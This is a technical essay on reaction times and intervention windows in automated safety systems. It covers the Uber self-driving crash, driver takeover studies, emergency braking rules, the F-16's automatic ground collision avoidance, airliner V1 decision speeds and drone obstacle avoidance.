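The board also blames the arrangement the operator worked under. Research on many kinds of automation has found that people are poor at watching for rare failures and get worse as the failures get rarer. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. Supervisors rarely looked at the video of the operators. After the crash, Uber went back to two people and added a camera system that sounds a chime when the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

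An earlier alert would hardly have helped. If the car had sounded one at the start of the action suppression instead of the end, the operator would have had 1.2 s before impact to look up, understand the situation and brake, but full braking had to begin within about 0.1 s of the alert to stop the car in time.

### How long does a takeover take?

Some newer systems let the driver stop watching the road. In conditional automation, which the industry calls level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The driver may read or write messages but has to take over on request. Designing such a system therefore requires measuring how much notice drivers need.

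For *Measuring the Transition Window in Conditional Automation*, Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues tested 40 drivers in a full-motion driving simulator at the University of Iowa. The drivers sorted emails on a phone while the car drove itself through traffic jams at 22 mph, and their pay depended partly on how many emails they handled. Twelve times during the drive, a stopped vehicle or a work zone blocked the lane and the car signaled the driver to take over. If the driver didn't take over in the time allowed, the car began to brake.

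The time allowed started at 7.5 s. For each type of request, it decreased after a success and increased after a failure, in steps that shrank from 1.6 s to 0.1 s. A takeover counted as successful if the driver began to brake or steer at least 4.6 s before reaching the obstacle. This threshold came from a separate group of drivers who had been watching the road all along.

Most drivers ended with 4 to 5 s of notice, and the 85th percentile was about 6.5 s. Where drivers were looking mattered most. Those looking at the road when the obstacle appeared usually succeeded, even with the shortest notice. Drivers who were looking down succeeded only about half the time overall. Their best success rate was 82%, with 7 to 7.5 s of notice, and with less notice it never exceeded 65%.

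The experiment gave drivers between 4.4 and 7.5 s of notice, so it could not measure needs outside that range. A driver who succeeded every time went from the longest notice to the shortest, so the cluster between 4 and 5 s consists largely of people who might have managed with less. The slowest drivers may need more than 7.5 s. Even with that much notice, nearly one in five takeovers by drivers who were looking down failed. Gaspar and colleagues point out that repeated requests in a short drive may have taught people to look up more often than they would on a real commute.

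If Uber's car in Tempe had alerted the operator at its first detection, the operator would have had 5.6 s before the impact. Drivers in the study who were looking down still failed 18% of the time with more notice than that. The comparison is rough because the simulated traffic moved at half the speed and the study measured the first response instead of the outcome. But it suggests that a person who has stopped watching the road can't serve as the backup when a car traveling at 44 mph detects an obstacle 107 m away.

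### Ten seconds under Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, the international rules for automated lane keeping, gives the driver more time. When the system reaches the limit of what it can handle, it asks the driver to take over, which the regulation calls a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before it begins to stop itself, unless there is a severe fault. The system must keep driving safely in the meantime. The regulation took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. The United States does not apply it.

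The Iowa study didn't test notice as long as ten seconds, so it can't show whether that is enough for the slowest drivers. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 m at 60 km/h and 361 m at 130 km/h. A comfortable stop from 130 km/h, at 4 m/s², adds another 163 m. The long-range radar on Uber's car reached 180 m. A car at motorway speed can give ten seconds' notice of something marked on its map, such as the end of the permitted stretch of road, but not of a pedestrian or fallen cargo that its sensors have only just detected.

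The regulation therefore treats the two cases differently. When a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. Uber's design instead left emergencies to the operator, when a person has the least time to respond.

### Driving from a distance

A remote operator has the same problem and must also work over a network. The car's cameras record the scene, a computer compresses the video, a mobile network carries it, and a screen shows it to the operator, whose commands then travel back. Each stage adds delay, and the total varies with coverage and traffic on the network.

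At 44 mph, a car travels 2 m in every 0.1 s of delay. If we assume round figures of 0.2 s for the picture to reach the operator and 0.1 s for the command to return, the car travels 6 m during these two delays. It travels 20 m in the second that an attentive person takes to react, so the operator's reaction adds more delay to a single emergency stop than a good connection does. A bad connection can become the main source of delay. If the video freezes for two seconds, the car travels 39 m before the operator can see anything new, which is nearly twice the distance it needs for a full stop.

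Continuous steering is more sensitive to delay. Weng and Yun's driving policy failed at a delay of about half the assumed 0.3 s. People anticipate better than the policy did, so that threshold does not apply directly to them. Delay does less harm if the remote person only gives advice, such as which way to go around a closed lane, while the car continues to brake for obstacles by itself. A slow answer then makes the car wait longer.

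Regulators have moved away from relying on a remote person. When Uber began testing in Arizona, a 2015 governor's order required only that someone inside or outside the vehicle direct its movement if necessary. A US proposal of June 2026 would require on-board systems to activate the brakes in cars without manual controls. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), this would rule out relying on command signals from outside the vehicle.

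### Automatic braking in ordinary cars

Most new cars now have some form of automatic emergency braking, the system that Uber switched off. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, brokered a 2016 promise by 20 carmakers to fit it to nearly all their light vehicles in the United States. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the carmakers have reached the last milestone.

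To meet the promise, a system only has to take 10 mph off the car's speed in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or 5 mph off in both. Many current models do much better, and IIHS has since introduced harder tests, including some with pedestrians at night. But a car that has the equipment may still be unable to prevent a crash like the one in Tempe.

A 2024 NHTSA rule sets a far higher standard. Automatic emergency braking systems will have to prevent collisions with other vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) gives the upper speed for pedestrians as 45 mph, which would just include the car in Tempe.

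The automatic emergency braking rule was due to apply to large carmakers from September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move this to September 2031. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that cars of model year 2025 had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. NHTSA also asks for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, the same concern that led Uber to build in its one-second delay.

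Stopping distances explain why high speed is difficult. From 62 mph (27.7 m/s), a car that brakes at 9 m/s² needs 43 m, so the system has to act at least 1.5 s before it would reach the obstacle, compared with 1.1 s at 44 mph. It has to be sure of a smaller and more distant object, and if it is wrong, it brakes hard in faster traffic. (Automatic ground avoidance in aircraft, covered in the next section, faces the same trade-off.)

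Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It argues that carmakers have had more than five years' notice, that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking, and that the government is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars that depend on it. The 90% figure is weaker support than it seems, because it includes systems that meet only the undemanding promise of 2016. The point about driverless cars is stronger, because if production systems still miss pedestrians in the dark, a regulator that eases the introduction of driverless cars needs another way to check that those cars detect pedestrians.

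### A brake test that starts after the decision

The June 2026 proposal does not provide that check. It would remove the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only software will ever drive. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* stresses that the required stopping distances stay the same. Automotive Testing Technology International, a trade magazine, gives the main requirement as stopping from 100 km/h within 70 m with cold brakes. NHTSA later gave the public 30 more days to comment on the plan.

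The test measures stopping distance from the moment the tester operates the brake control. It therefore includes actuation delay and braking but not sensing latency or decision time, so, as Automotive Testing Technology International notes, it doesn't show whether the software issued the command in time. The car in Tempe could brake at 9.0 m/s², which stops it from 100 km/h in about 43 m, plus the distance it travels while the braking force builds up, so its brakes would have passed comfortably. NHTSA is developing separate requirements for how automated cars perform in real driving situations.

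It is also unclear what counts as operating the brake in a car without a pedal. The industry has no agreed electronic equivalent of a driver stamping on the pedal, and the proposal lets each manufacturer specify the signal. That choice could decide whether a car passes, because any limits in the driving software affect the test only if the signal goes through that software. Under Uber's old limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³, the same Volvo would have needed about 74 m to stop from 100 km/h and would have failed.

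## Aircraft: automatic ground avoidance and the take-off decision speed

If a pilot is about to fly into the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighter aircraft takes over the controls, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control. Uber's test car, by contrast, left emergencies to the person in the driver's seat. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's description of the system, attributes 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground. Typically the pilot has blacked out in a tight turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too long on a target.

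In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, an average of more than 270 m per second. A recorded voice warned of the low altitude, and the instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. At the third call Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet (900 m) above the ground.

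### One manoeuvre, predicted continuously

On the F-16, the system always recovers by rolling to wings level and pulling up, normally at 5 g but at as little as 2 g at low speed, where the wings can't produce enough lift for 5 g. While the pilot flies, the computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began immediately. It compares this path with an onboard terrain map and starts the recovery when the path comes too close to the ground. The pilot can override the system.

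To save computing time, the software scans a fan-shaped area ahead and keeps only the highest point at each distance. This errs on the safe side, but in early test flights it treated canyon walls as ground ahead and kept pilots from flying as low as they wanted. Engineers added a check that reduces unwanted recoveries by narrowing the scan when a pilot is deliberately flying low, though this also reduces protection.

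The height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive depends on its speed v, the dive angle γ and the strength of the pull n, measured in g:

height lost = (v²/g) × ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

This assumes constant speed, wings already level and a pull that reaches full strength at once. With h for the height above flat ground, minus a safety buffer, the time left before the recovery must begin is:

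T = (h − height lost)/(v sin γ)

Air Force engineers call T "Time Available". As in the formula for the car and the crate, the distance left over after the manoeuvre is divided by the closing speed. The F-16's system starts a recovery only after T has fallen below 1.5 s, and it has to start before T reaches zero. For three dives, without a buffer and rounded to 10 m, this gives:

| Dive | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in 1.5 s before it | Greatest height at which the system may act |
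|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s, 45° down, 5 g pull | 450 m | 270 m | 720 m |
| 250 m/s, 10° down, 5 g pull | 20 m | 70 m | 90 m |
| 130 m/s, 45° down, 2 g pull | 440 m | 140 m | 580 m |

In the fast, steep dive, the aircraft is 4.0 s from impact when the system may first act and 2.5 s from impact when the recovery can no longer prevent a crash. If the aircraft first has to roll upright, it loses another 177 m of height for each second it spends rolling. The slow aircraft loses about as much height in the pull-up as the fast one because it can pull only 2 g.

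A pilot can still recover shortly after T = 0. An F-16 can pull 9 g at high speed, and in the fast, steep dive this would lose about 230 m instead of 450 m, which gives an alert pilot roughly one more second. (The student in 2016 regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder than the system did.) Hobbs and colleagues define a state as safe only if the controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. By this definition, a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 mph is already unsafe, though it hasn't hit anything yet. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on which manoeuvres the controller can use. A system with a choice of escapes can wait longer. The US Navy's ground warning system for the F/A-18 predicts two, one of them a climbing turn, and gives no recovery warning while either would still work.

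### How pilots set the threshold

The 1.5 s threshold comes from flight tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California in 1997. Test pilots flew towards the ground and triggered an automatic recovery themselves when they felt comfortable doing so. If the recovery felt acceptable, they repeated the run lower. After each run they rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had triggered the recovery sooner or later than intended (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). Recoveries that began with more than 1.5 s left felt like a nuisance.

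Lyons and colleagues call this interval the "nuisance budget". Earlier efforts measured it as a height above the ground, but no single height suits every dive. In the table, 1.5 s corresponds to 270 m in the fast, steep dive and 70 m in the shallow one.

The threshold also serves as an indirect test of whether the pilot is able to fly. According to Aviation Today (2018), a pilot who was conscious and knew where the ground was would have reacted by then. The system can therefore treat the absence of a pull-up as sufficient evidence that the pilot is unable to fly, without a sensor for consciousness.

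According to Lyons and colleagues, the same time limit applies to all aircraft because the predicted manoeuvre already accounts for differences in performance. That is plausible for other fighters, but it needs testing for tankers and transports because the 1997 flights used an F-16. The volunteers were also test pilots, who are probably comfortable closer to the ground than most squadron pilots. If so, the system acts later than an ordinary pilot would want, which reduces unwanted recoveries but leaves less margin for error.

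### Why avoiding the collision comes third

The designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that this puts avoiding collisions, the system's main task, below not impeding the pilot.

Meeting the first requirement can mean that the system does nothing. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* gives the example of a system that switches itself off when it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, because a pull in the wrong direction would fly the aircraft into the ground.

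The second requirement covers both false alarms and recoveries that are needed but come too early. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) uses "nuisance" for both. Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and Navy pilots routinely disabled an early ground-proximity system before take-off because it gave so many unneeded warnings. A design that prevents 98% of crashes and is never turned off would save more aircraft than one that intervenes more readily and prevents every crash when it is on, but that 5% of pilots turn off.

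Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the main reason for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked two arrows on the display that move together as a recovery approaches. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would, which would cancel the safety gain.

Waiting until the last moment is defensible here because the recovery still works when the wait ends, which Uber's action suppression did not ensure.

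### Twelve aircraft saved

Auto GCAS prevented its first crash in 1995, during testing. A fault caused an automatic bombing system to roll an F-16 towards the ground from 500 feet. Auto GCAS began its recovery at 420 feet, and the aircraft levelled out at 290 feet. The pilot reacted half a second after the system. Engineers later calculated that a recovery begun half a second later would have bottomed out 475 feet lower, which is 185 feet below the ground.

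The main test programme ended in 2010. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that runs its combat aircraft, reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. But this result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.18%, and service flying is less controlled than testing. The test team found the system free of nuisance activations. After recreating nine types of past F-16 accident in flight, the team concluded that the system would have prevented 98% of such accidents.

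The concept of an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) dates from the mid-1980s. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, attributes part of the long delay before adoption to data storage, which was not yet good enough for operational aircraft. It attributes the eventual adoption to the money saved. Air Combat Command cites an estimate that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS preserves $65 worth of aircraft.

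The system entered service on the F-16 in late 2014. In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary credited it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The higher count is best read as a minimum, because Lockheed Martin's page gives the same numbers next to a passage that refers to June 2019 as a future date.

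The F-16 crash rate suggests that most of the Auto GCAS saves were real, meaning that the pilots would not have pulled up in time without it. Between 2000 and 2013 the United States lost 17 F-16s, or 1.2 a year, in crashes that the system could have prevented. Twelve saves in twelve years is close to that rate. If all twelve came in the first six years, the rate would be two a year, and it would be more doubtful that most were real. The tallies of saves don't include unwanted activations in service, so the claim of nuisance-free operation rests mainly on the tests.

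The system is spreading to other aircraft. The F-35 received it in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. Sweden developed a version for its Gripen fighter, and Israel has ordered the system for its F-16s. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers are next.

Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today in 2018 that they had no near-term plans to add automatic ground avoidance to airliners. An airliner has a second pilot who may notice the danger, and it climbs too slowly for a last-second pull-up over a mountain. It would have to turn away, or start climbing miles earlier.

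### Crashes it did not prevent

In April 2019 a Japanese F-35A that did not yet have Auto GCAS dived into the Pacific at night, probably because its pilot had become disoriented. Lockheed Martin planned to begin fitting the system to the F-35 that June.

Even when fitted, Auto GCAS needs a reliable GPS position and an accurate terrain map. Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha* describes a night flight in Michigan in December 2020 on which the pilot lost satellite data shortly after take-off and decided to realign the navigation system in the air. The aircraft crashed and the pilot died. The Air National Guard was due to receive Auto GCAS on its older F-16s only that year, so the crash doesn't establish that the system failed. But it does show a weakness in the design, because a navigation fault can distract or disorient a pilot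 and at the same time deprive the system of the data it needs.

The ground-avoidance system does not prevent collisions with other aircraft, so Lockheed Martin and the US government developed a separate system for that. The designers of the ground-avoidance system also did not intend it to prevent crashes with the landing gear down. Its map won't show a mast built after the terrain survey.

### V1: the last speed for stopping

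An airliner on its take-off run also has a deadline, but the crew works it out before the aircraft moves. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop the aircraft and still bring it to rest within the distance allowed. It is also the lowest speed from which the aircraft can continue safely after an engine failure. The crew obtains it from the aircraft's weight, the runway, the wind and the temperature. One pilot calls out "V1" at that speed, and at many airlines the captain then takes their hand off the thrust levers.

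Certification rules build reaction time into the calculation by allowing at least one second between an engine failure and the pilot's first action, so the failure has to happen before V1 for a stop to be possible. The stopping distance includes an allowance equal to two seconds of travel at V1, plus the braking distance. The dry-runway calculation leaves out reverse thrust, so using it gives the crew some extra stopping power.

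In round figures chosen for illustration, an airliner might have a V1 of 140 knots (72 m/s), accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 3.5 m/s². It would need 1,296 m to reach V1, 144 m for the two-second allowance and 741 m to brake, or 2,181 m in all. If the runway is exactly that long, and closing the throttles and building up the brakes uses the whole allowance, a pilot who acts one second late leaves the end of the runway at about 56 knots, and one who acts two seconds late leaves it at about 80 knots. The overrun is this fast because the aircraft keeps accelerating during the delay, so it starts braking at a higher speed with less runway left.

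Continuing the take-off is usually safer. The rules require the aircraft to be able to reach a height of 35 feet by the end of the take-off distance on a dry runway, even if one engine fails at the worst moment. Once airborne, the crew has time to deal with the fault and can land with the full length of a runway ahead. A US government and industry study of 74 overruns after rejected take-offs between 1959 and 1990 found that in more than half, the pilot began stopping at a speed above V1.

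The risks of stopping rise well before V1. At 80 knots the aircraft in the example has a third of the energy it will have at V1, and in a stop the brakes must absorb most of that energy as heat. Many airlines therefore tell crews to reject the take-off for almost any fault up to 80 or 100 knots, and only for serious faults after that. If the limit is 80 knots, the intervention window for minor faults closes after about 21 s. For another 15 s, until V1, the aircraft can still stop, but it may overheat its brakes and burst its tyres. On a runway longer than the minimum, the last point at which the aircraft can physically stop comes after V1.

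### A burst tyre just after V1

On 19 September 2008 a Learjet 60 was taking off at night from Columbia, South Carolina. Within about two seconds of the V1 call, its underinflated tyres began to fail. The captain rejected the take-off. The jet ran off the end of the runway, crossed a road and hit an embankment, killing both pilots and two of the four passengers.

The NTSB attributed the accident to poor tyre maintenance and to the captain's decision to stop after V1, contrary to training and procedure. The tyre failure had also damaged equipment in the wheel well, which caused the thrust reversers to close and the engines to push the aircraft forwards while the crew was trying to stop. V1 is calculated for working wheels and brakes, so a burst tyre is a particularly bad reason to stop after V1, although the noise and shaking make stopping tempting.

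The rule to continue a take-off after V1 has an exception for an aircraft that can't fly. In March 2017, the crew of an MD-83 at Ypsilanti, Michigan, had direct evidence that theirs couldn't when the nose would not lift after V1. Wind had damaged the elevator while the aircraft was parked. The crew abandoned the take-off and overran the runway, and all 116 people on board survived.

### A limit that moves and one that doesn't

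Auto GCAS recalculates its limit throughout the flight from the aircraft's actual speed, attitude and position, whereas V1 stays the same even if the take-off doesn't go as planned. If the aircraft in the example accelerates 10% more slowly than expected, it reaches V1 after 1,440 m instead of 1,296 m. The extra 144 m equals the distance covered in the two-second allowance, and the airspeed indicator does not show it.

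In Melbourne in March 2009, the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340 used a take-off weight 100 tonnes too low, so the aircraft accelerated too slowly at the thrust they had set. It struck its tail and only just got into the air at the end of the runway.

A fixed decision speed helps pilots because both know it before the take-off run, and neither has to work out a stopping distance at 140 knots. Airbus has developed a function that compares actual with expected acceleration during the run and warns the crew if the aircraft is accelerating too slowly. The warning comes early enough for a stop at moderate speed, but V1 does not change.

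## Drones: how sensing latency limits safe speed

Auto GCAS compares an aircraft's path with a stored terrain map, so it has data on a mountain long before the aircraft gets there. A small drone in a wood or a warehouse usually has no such map. It can react to an obstacle only after its sensors detect it, often from just a few metres away. The faster the drone flies, the less time it has to dodge, which limits its safe speed.

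In *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (2019), Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza analysed this limit for a robot crossing unknown, cluttered surroundings. They assumed that the obstacles stand still and that the robot, being in a hurry, never slows down and can only dodge sideways. The highest safe speed then depends on how far the robot can sense, how long it takes to react and how hard it can accelerate. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, restate the result as a formula, given here with simpler symbols:

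v = s/(τ + 2√(r/a))

Here s is the distance at which the drone detects the obstacle, τ is the latency before the command to dodge, r is the distance the drone has to move sideways, and a is its sideways acceleration. The drone accelerates over the first half of r and brakes over the second, and each half takes √(r/a). It must not travel forward more than s during the latency and the dodge combined.

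The 2019 analysis put the latency at 26 ms for a single ordinary camera, 17 ms for a stereo pair and 7 ms for an event camera (explained below). Mandaokar and Rinner entered these values into the formula with a range of 2 m, a sideways movement of 0.8 m and an acceleration of 10 m/s². The resulting safe speeds were 3.38, 3.43 and 3.49 m/s, respectively. The event camera is almost four times as fast as the single camera but raises the safe speed by only about 3%, because the dodge itself takes 0.57 s.

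The gain is larger on a more powerful drone. Drone Below's *Event Cameras Help Autonomous Drones Duck and Dive* (2019) reported that an event camera would raise the safe speed by about 12% on a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) whose thrust was 20 times its weight. The strongest quadrotors of the time produced thrust of about 10 times their weight.

### What a faster sensor is worth

A simplified version of the formula makes the effect easier to see. It lets the drone accelerate sideways all the way, without braking at the end:

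v = s/(τ + √(2r/a))

For a sensing range of 5 m and a sideways movement of 0.5 m, the two versions give these safe speeds:

| Version | Sideways acceleration | Latency 100 ms | Latency 10 ms | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 10 m/s² | 12.0 m/s | 15.3 m/s | 28% |
| Simplified | 40 m/s² | 19.4 m/s | 29.7 m/s | 54% |
| With sideways braking | 10 m/s² | 9.1 m/s | 10.9 m/s | 20% |
| With sideways braking | 40 m/s² | 15.5 m/s | 21.4 m/s | 39% |

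Faster sensing helps most on agile drones. At 10 m/s² the simplified dodge takes 0.32 s, so a latency of 100 ms is about a quarter of the total time. At 40 m/s² the dodge takes 0.16 s, and the same latency is well over a third. By contrast, doubling the sensing range doubles the safe speed in every row of the table.

A drone flying below its maximum safe speed has time to spare. At 10 m/s, it reaches an obstacle 5 m away in 0.5 s. With an acceleration of 10 m/s² and a latency of 100 ms, it has 0.08 s left before it must begin to dodge. Cutting the latency to 10 ms leaves 0.17 s, about twice as long, but raises the maximum safe speed by only 28%.

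The car in the crate example had a long period in which it could stop only by braking hard enough to hurt someone. A drone carries no passengers, so it can use its full acceleration with little harm, provided there is free space beside it. Its intervention window therefore closes at nearly the same moment that it reaches the point of no return.

A quadrotor also has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) includes the time this takes in the speed limit. If tilting takes 50 ms (an assumed figure), the maximum speed in the table's best case falls from 29.7 to 22.9 m/s. A faster camera therefore raises the speed limit less on a drone with slow motors, and vice versa.

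### Cameras without frames

An ordinary camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 ms between them, in which a ball flying at 10 m/s travels 33 cm. In an event camera, each pixel sends its own signal whenever the brightness it measures changes, rather than the camera taking pictures. *Event-based Vision* (2019), a survey, reports that these sensors have delays on the order of microseconds and lists very high dynamic range and low power consumption among their other advantages. Event cameras also produce very little motion blur.

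The sensor responds within microseconds, but the drone takes longer to move because its software must first pick out the signals from an approaching object. The drone's own motion shifts the whole background across the image and sets off pixels everywhere. In 2020, Falanga and colleagues at the University of Zurich separated the two kinds of signal by collecting them for 10 ms at a time, correcting for the drone's rotation and grouping what was left. The processing took 3.5 ms, a figure often quoted for the system. According to Mandaokar and Rinner, this figure excludes the time needed to collect the signals, estimate the object's position and calculate the command.

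The University of Zurich reports that the system detected 81 to 97% of thrown objects, depending on their size and distance. The drone avoided more than 90% of the objects thrown straight at it, including a ball thrown from 3 m away at 10 m/s. It needed two cameras for objects of unknown size, but only one if the software had the size in advance.

That ball arrives in 0.3 s. In that time, a drone that accelerates sideways at 10 m/s² moves 42 cm if its latency is 10 ms, but only 20 cm if its latency is 100 ms. An earlier experiment in the same laboratory was slower, with a top speed of 3.5 m/s and onboard detection running 100 times a second (slides by Scaramuzza and Gallego, 2019).

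*EVDodgeNet* (2019) used neural networks instead of hand-written rules, and its drone could dodge two objects thrown at the same time. VentureBeat's *AI helps drones dodge fast moving objects* reports a success rate of 70 to 86% over more than 200 trials, with objects thrown or flown from at least 17 feet (5 m) away. The researchers laid patterned carpets on the floor to give the cameras clear contours, so the rate may be lower over plain ground.

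Software that filters out the background to find a moving ball also filters out stationary obstacles such as trees, as *An End-to-end Flight Control Network for High-speed UAV Obstacle Avoidance* (2026) points out. The system in that paper combines the event camera with a depth sensor to solve this. *Monocular Event-Based Vision for Obstacle Avoidance with a Quadrotor* (2024) describes a drone that avoided stationary obstacles with a single event camera, but crashed more easily at 1 m/s than at 5 m/s. Faster flight improved the distance estimates, probably because each pixel responds only to change and a slow drone produces little change. The speed formula doesn't capture this effect because it treats sensing range as fixed.

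### Where the time goes now

In 2019 the sensor was usually the largest part of the delay between an obstacle's appearance and the command to dodge, according to Drone Below. In Mandaokar and Rinner's system of 2026 it no longer is. They fitted a 2 kg quadrotor with a car radar that delivers 100 measurements a second, and ran all the software on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer. The indoor flights give this breakdown for a ball approaching at 6 m/s:

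| Stage | Time | Distance the ball covers |
|---|---|---|
| Processing one radar measurement | 14 ms | 0.08 m |
| From first tracking the ball to triggering the dodge (median) | 61 ms | 0.37 m |
| Moving 0.8 m sideways at 15 m/s² (calculated) | 330 ms | 2.0 m |

The drone's dodge now takes about four fifths of the time. The software spends most of the rest refining its estimate of the ball's path, and a faster sensor shortens this step only if it also gives better data. Radar has an advantage because it measures an object's speed directly, while a camera has to compare several images.

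Mandaokar and Rinner conclude that detection range matters more than latency. Event-camera processing is about 10 ms faster than theirs, but at their highest closing speed, 14.6 m/s, a ball gets only 15 cm closer in that time. Their drone, hovering outdoors, began to dodge when the ball was still 8 to 9.5 m away on average, compared with about 3 m for the event camera.

The comparison of ranges is less solid than the conclusion because the throwing distances differed. The university describes a ball thrown from 3 m in the Zurich test, so the drone could not have detected it in flight any farther away. Mandaokar and Rinner threw from at least 10 m outdoors. When they threw from 5 m indoors, their drone began to dodge at an average distance of 3 to 4 m.

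Their other tests support the conclusion better. They calculated the critical distance at which the drone must begin its dodge to be certain of clearing the ball. By this measure, the drone dodged in time in 15 of the 20 indoor flights. Accelerating at 50 m/s² instead of 15 m/s² would have raised the number only to 16, because the radar detected the ball too late in the remaining flights.

Sensor speed still affects range. When Mandaokar and Rinner replayed 300 recorded throws using only every third radar measurement, the number triggered in time fell from 283 to 183. For the tennis ball, the smallest of the three balls, it fell from 90 to 36 out of 100. A weak echo doesn't show up in every measurement, so a sensor that measures less often tends to find a small object later, when it is closer. The effect is smaller for balls that would have passed off-centre. When the balls' actual paths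 were taken into account, the number fell only from 298 to 288.

Limited computing power also constrains the smallest drones. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that most event-camera systems run on a ground computer or on computers that draw 10 W or more. A nano-drone can supply only about 1 W, so it must use simpler software or send its data away for processing, which adds radio-link delay.

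### Racing and fast encounters

Racing drones fly faster than most of these test machines, but their obstacles are more predictable. The Robotics and Perception Group's *Agile Drone Flight* describes a drone that flies through gates at up to 40 km/h (11 m/s) with accelerations of up to 2 g. Its software turns camera pixels directly into control commands, without first calculating the drone's position. If the drone could use all 2 g to dodge sideways, the simplified formula would give a maximum latency of 0.23 s for a half-metre dodge at a range of 5 m.

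A racing drone could not tolerate nearly that much delay in practice, because it has to correct its course continuously. The driving policy that Weng and Yun tested broke down at a delay of about 0.15 s. At 11 m/s, a delay of 50 ms also puts the drone more than half a metre past the place where the camera took the picture.

In 2025 work described on its *Drone Racing* page, the same laboratory trained such pixel-to-command software from scratch. Earlier methods had to reward the software for keeping useful landmarks in view, but the new software learned to point the camera at them without such a reward. This matters because a drone can't react to a gate outside its field of view, however fast its sensor is. *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) cites work by Andersen and colleagues, who used an event camera to detect gates in a real racing task.

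Avoiding another aircraft requires much more sensing range. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) reports flight tests of a camera-only collision-avoidance system at closing speeds of up to 144 km/h (40 m/s). At that top speed, if one aircraft has to move 10 m sideways at 10 m/s² and has a latency of 0.1 s, the simplified formula gives a minimum detection distance of 61 m. Latency accounts for only 4 m of this, and the other 57 m is the distance the aircraft close during the 1.4 s sideways move.

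### Obstacles that move, or appear too close

The 2019 formula assumes stationary obstacles. If the obstacle is flying towards the drone, its speed must be subtracted from the permitted closing speed. In the table above, a drone with an acceleration of 10 m/s² and a latency of 100 ms may close in on an obstacle at 12.0 m/s. If a ball is coming at 10 m/s, the drone may fly at 2.0 m/s. Cutting the latency to 10 ms more than doubles this to 5.3 m/s, a much larger proportional gain than with a stationary obstacle.

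No sensor can prevent a collision if the obstacle first appears too close, such as when somebody steps out from behind a wall. At 10 m/s, the same drone needs 4.2 m to react and dodge, and would still need 3.2 m with no latency. The only protection is to fly more slowly wherever something blocks the view. If the drone can see only 2 m ahead, its maximum safe speed under the simplified formula is 4.8 m/s with a latency of 100 ms and 6.1 m/s with 10 ms.

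Mandaokar and Rinner's critical distance is stricter than this, because the drone must finish its sideways movement before the ball comes within 0.8 m. For a ball approaching at 6 m/s, the critical distance is about 2.8 m if the dodge is triggered at once, and any delay increases it. In one flight in the dark, the software took 0.22 s to trigger the dodge, which added 1 m. Dodges that began inside the critical distance still succeeded in 7 of the 15 outdoor flights in which the drone was moving forward, partly because the drone also brakes while it dodges.

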